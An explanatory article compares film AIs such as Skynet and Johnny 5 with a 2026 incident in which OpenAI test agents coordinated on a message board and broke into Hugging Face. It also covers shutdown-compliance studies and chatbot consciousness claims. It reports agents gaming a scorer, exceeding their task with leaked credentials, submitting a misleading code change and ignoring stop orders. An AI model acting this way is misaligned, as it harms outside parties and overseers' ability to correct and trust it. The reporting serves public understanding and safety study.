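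News reports have confused the dates. An agent found working login details for Hugging Face on 10 July, and the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July, the day before "Skynet Day". OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, dates the break-in to 22 July, more than a week late. OpenAI was also slow to learn that it was responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

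Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for dangers, told his colleagues to remember the moment as "the first true AI safety incident", according to WTOP. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Brumfiel, on NPR, was struck by how zany and weird the agents' messages were. They reminded him of the end of *Ex Machina*, when viewers realise that they never knew what the robot was thinking, but he wasn't sure that we were heading for "The Terminator" yet. Unlike the people in *Ex Machina*, the investigators could read the agents' reasoning, which is much better than nothing, though what a model writes may not fully match the process behind its actions.

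### Bodies and awakenings

The agents were programs on company computers, with nothing like the robot body that most people remember from *The Terminator*. Nobody had to destroy a machine to stop them. Many stopped on 12 July when their runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off the rest a day later. But having no body also made the agents easier to multiply. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them at about the same time, which no one could do with humanoid robots.

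Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 in the morning, and the trouble starts at once. At OpenAI, it would be hard to pick a single moment when the trouble started. On 12 May, during training, an agent considered leaving a note for other agents, judged that it probably wouldn't work, and left one anyway to ask about a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet. OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack. During that run, agents searched more and more often for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour.

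The agents could have done all of this without becoming conscious. OpenAI compares their behavior to that of a game-playing program from about ten years ago, which was supposed to win a boat race but learned to collect the same targets over and over because that earned it points. Both are examples of reward hacking, and nobody thinks the boat-racing program was conscious.

The transcripts contain something like the awakening scene in a robot film. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent wrote, and then, "We've found other agents!" A language model has learned from a great deal of writing by excited people, so the capital letters are weak evidence about whether it felt anything. The discovery mattered because agents with separate tasks could now share what they had found.

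### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They then read a research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that having the flag wasn't enough. They expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

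OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. The agents could have handed in their flags on the first night and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents were mostly trying to get a good score, and Hugging Face had something that might help. This is very far from hatred, and Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching machine is a much better guide to it than the killer robot on the poster. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the worst cases, an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description.

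However, Fortune also wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", which the transcripts published a month later contradict. One agent noted that the group was attacking an outside company with a leaked password, and that this was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky. It then returned to its goal. A machine can harm people without hating them, even when it has the information it needs to see that the harm is wrong.

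### One mind or many

Skynet is a single network with a single plan. At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one experimental model, which may have made it easy for them to cooperate. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too short to follow, possibly because the sender and the reader were the same or similar models doing similar work.

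The agents were divided, though. One became a kind of manager and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others complained that their colleagues ignored requests to pause and blocked their work. Some agents left when they saw what the group was doing, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents also sacrificed themselves, which Skynet would never do. Learning about the scorer sometimes meant running an experiment that would probably ruin an agent's own task or end its run. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to volunteer. Many of the agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose. People who expect every advanced AI to try to preserve itself would not have predicted this. An agent has a reason to keep running if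 that helps it achieve its goal, and here stopping sometimes helped more.

### Brilliant and confused

Film machines are usually very good at what they do, and when they fail, it is because the hero has found a weakness. The agents at OpenAI were skilled hackers who combined several previously unknown flaws to get the access they wanted. But they misunderstood the purpose of the exercise. In early July they sent so much traffic through the server they were using that it broke down, which brought in the security team. Several agents also crashed their own machines while trying new techniques.

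The agents were also easily persuaded. One planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused after writing that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on.

An AI that makes silly mistakes can still do harm. Many people find such mistakes reassuring because a machine that can't count the letters in a word seems unlikely to conquer the world, and they may be right about that. But the agents that compromised Hugging Face's servers had misunderstood the test, and the servers were no less compromised for it. An attacker with a mistaken idea of what it needs may also be harder to predict than one with a sensible plan.

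### Switching the machine off

Researchers have found milder versions of Skynet's resistance to shutdown in tests of real models, but the results depend heavily on the models' instructions.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted it as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem. With no other guidance, it complied in 7 percent of 1,000 trials, though some of the failures were harmless, such as handing in its answers early. When the researchers told it in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied 84 percent of the time. When they also told it that this mattered more than the maths, it complied every time, even if they added that they would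 wipe it and replace it with a newer model.

The researchers concluded that it was unclear to the model which instruction came first and that the model had no strong drive to survive. A reader objected that the result was still worrying because the model had reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its job, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. The reader added that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a cleverer model might find. One of the researchers replied that the model was trying to finish a particular task, and that the experiment gave no evidence that it would try to preserve itself in general.

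Both could be right. The model's behaviour can be dangerous even if it doesn't care about its own survival, but if it resists only because of the task, clear instructions should help a great deal, as they did here.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), a larger test, shows another complication. The researchers took recorded sessions of agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and had seven models continue the conversation. In the main runs, a model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request was genuine. In other runs it had no way to check. The researchers also hid 32 fake requests, which a model should not obey, in files and data that each model read during its work. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

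| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

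When the models can't check who is asking them to stop, Fable 5 looks much more like Skynet than Gemini does. But Gemini also stopped for most of the fake requests, and anyone who could slip a sentence into its files could have switched it off. Some of what looks like resistance is caution about strangers, and it mostly disappears when the model can check who is asking.

Models still sometimes fail to stop when ordered to. In sessions drawn from real software developers' work, 61 percent of these failures came after the model had checked the signature on the order and found it genuine. When models gave reasons, they often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was almost used up, and wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

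HAL tells the astronaut that it won't open the door, but real models that fail to stop when asked usually don't say so. In the runs without a signature check, 77 percent of the failures involved no refusal, and the model just kept working. An operator who waited for a refusal would miss most of these cases. The failures are also weak evidence of rebellion, because the researchers measured whether a model stopped when asked, not whether it would fight an operator who tried to shut it down.

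*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported more dramatic behaviour in other tests, where models schemed to prevent the shutdown of other models. Such findings come from artificial situations. To assess how reliable they are, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies on whether each measured what it claimed to measure and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They called the evidence for self-preservation, and for loss of control as a whole, "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean that the danger is unlikely. The review covers only systems available up to the middle of 2025, so it leaves out the models that attacked Hugging Face.

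### "I am alive"

In *Short Circuit*, Johnny 5 insists that it is alive, and the audience knows this is true because it has seen the lightning strike that changed the robot. A similar real case began in 2022, when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that a language model called LaMDA was sentient. In conversations he published, LaMDA's replies described feelings and a fear of being turned off. Google disagreed with Lemoine and later dismissed him. The film would have made him the hero, but his only evidence was what the program had written.

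A chatbot's claim to be conscious is poor evidence that it is, because language models learn from text by people, who are conscious and often write about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the view of the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and his colleagues, who treat a chatbot's conversation as role-play. You can't tell from a script whether an actor who says "I'm frightened" is frightened.

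Developers can also train a model to say almost anything about itself. For *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, asked Gemini 3 Flash whether it was conscious. Its answer began, "The short answer? No." She thinks this answer very probably reflects training rather than any real self-examination. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes the opposite kind of training, in which examples taught models to argue for their own continued operation. In one example, the answer to "Are you alive?" is that the model is not biologically alive, but that a shutdown would destroy a great deal of accumulated knowledge and unfinished work. A viewer of *Short Circuit* would find that answer moving, but it is as weak as Gemini's denial as evidence of whether a model is conscious.

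*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reports wide agreement among experts that today's chatbots aren't conscious, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Comșa thinks the question can't be settled at present because scientists have no accepted theory of consciousness, even for people. She would prefer chatbots to say that it can't be settled when someone asks.

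Many people are open to the idea that machines can be conscious. In one survey, about 20 percent of American adults thought that sentient AI already existed. In another study, most people were willing to attribute at least some consciousness to a language model, a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) notes that people were already responding strongly in the 1960s to ELIZA, a program that rearranged what they typed and returned it. The paper also cites research in which people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to think it conscious. Frequent use may create that impression, or people who already have it may use the program more.

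In a small Korean study by Kang and colleagues, which Comșa describes, people read samples of a chatbot's conversation and judged how likely it was to be conscious. They gave higher ratings when the chatbot reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, and lower ones when it displayed a lot of knowledge. Number 5 wins Crosby over in the same way, with the butterfly and the laugh rather than the list of ingredients. The writers of *Short Circuit* seem to have understood well what makes people believe a machine has a mind. But a chatbot can produce both signs on request, so Crosby's test wouldn't be much use today.

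### Whether good values come with intelligence

Number 5 becomes conscious and then works out that killing is wrong. The Hugging Face incident is a fair test of the second part of this idea, because the agents were capable and many of them recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them joined in. They reasoned that the attack would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help other agents.

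A few agents behaved more like Johnny 5. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, raised the ethics of this with the group, and was told not to. Since nearly all the agents were copies of one model, those that refused were probably no more intelligent than those that joined.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. With the instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. If OpenAI's own figure is even roughly right, the model's conduct depended far more on how people had set it up than on how intelligent it was. The agents were intelligent enough to recognise that an action was wrong, but they didn't reliably avoid it.

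### Company and remote control

*Rocky IV* predicted today's companion chatbots fairly well. Programs such as Replika offer lonely people much the same companionship as Paulie's robot, but without a body. Some people discuss their artificial romantic partners on internet forums. Comșa suggests that having no body may even help, because a chat with a program looks just like a chat with a distant friend, and there is no almost-human face to unsettle anyone.

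How a company describes its product also affects what people believe about it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that calling language models companions changed people's beliefs about whether they can have intentions, remember things or feel tired. Rocky presented the robot to Paulie as a friend, which may have partly shaped how Paulie saw it.

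People who sense a mind in a chatbot tend to have longer and more meaningful conversations with it, according to research that Comșa reviews. They may also be easier to manipulate. Yet in one study, people who thought an AI more conscious were less willing to follow its advice, possibly because they expected it to have human failings. So attachment and trust don't always go together. In the worst cases, which the press calls "AI psychosis", a chatbot encourages someone's belief that something imaginary is real. This doesn't happen to Paulie. He also owns his robot, whereas a companion chatbot runs on the computers of a company that can change the chatbot's personality overnight.

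Some physical robots still work much as Sico did. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people helped operate them remotely. A year later, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home. It said its staff could take control, with the owner's agreement, to do chores the robot hadn't learned.

Doornick had to stay close to Sico, but the operator of a modern humanoid can be in another city, looking at somebody's kitchen through the robot's cameras. This is useful because developers can use recordings of the operator's movements to train the robot to do the job alone. But a demonstration under remote control shows only what the robot's body can do. If people see it fold a shirt and conclude that it understands laundry, they are making the same mistake as those who thought Sico was listening to them.

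### What the films leave out

Films rarely show training, since there is nothing to see. Skynet starts to learn when its builders switch it on, whereas OpenAI's agents had picked up the habits behind the attack during training months earlier, partly because cheating had sometimes been rewarded. The company thinks they also learned to contact each other through training. It had trained models to work in teams on some tasks, and they carried this over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

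Films also tend to leave out ordinary workplace mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a breakdown in July didn't know how significant this was. They fixed the flaw they had found, rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the messages, and let the tests restart. Within about a day, the agents were writing to each other again. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had connected it to these tests. Unlike Skynet's operators, who panic and try to shut it down, OpenAI's staff dealt with the breakdown sensibly, as far as they understood it, and went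 back to work.

The Skynet story also leaves out machines that do what their owners want, which can be as dangerous as machines that don't. WTOP describes Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely it considers them to be militants. The Israeli military says that its analysts check the results independently with senior officers. Nobody had lost control of Lavender, though a Reddit user called it Skynet with a pleasant name. People chose to build it, and they decide how much checking is enough. Criminals who deliberately use hacking agents will also be in control of them, and OpenAI expects such use as these abilities spread.

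The old film *WarGames*, in which a computer can't tell a game from a war, comes close to a case from 2026. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and at first found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of outside organisations. One difference from the film is that Anthropic's models, which were taking part in hacking exercises, had been told in their instructions that everything around them was simulated.
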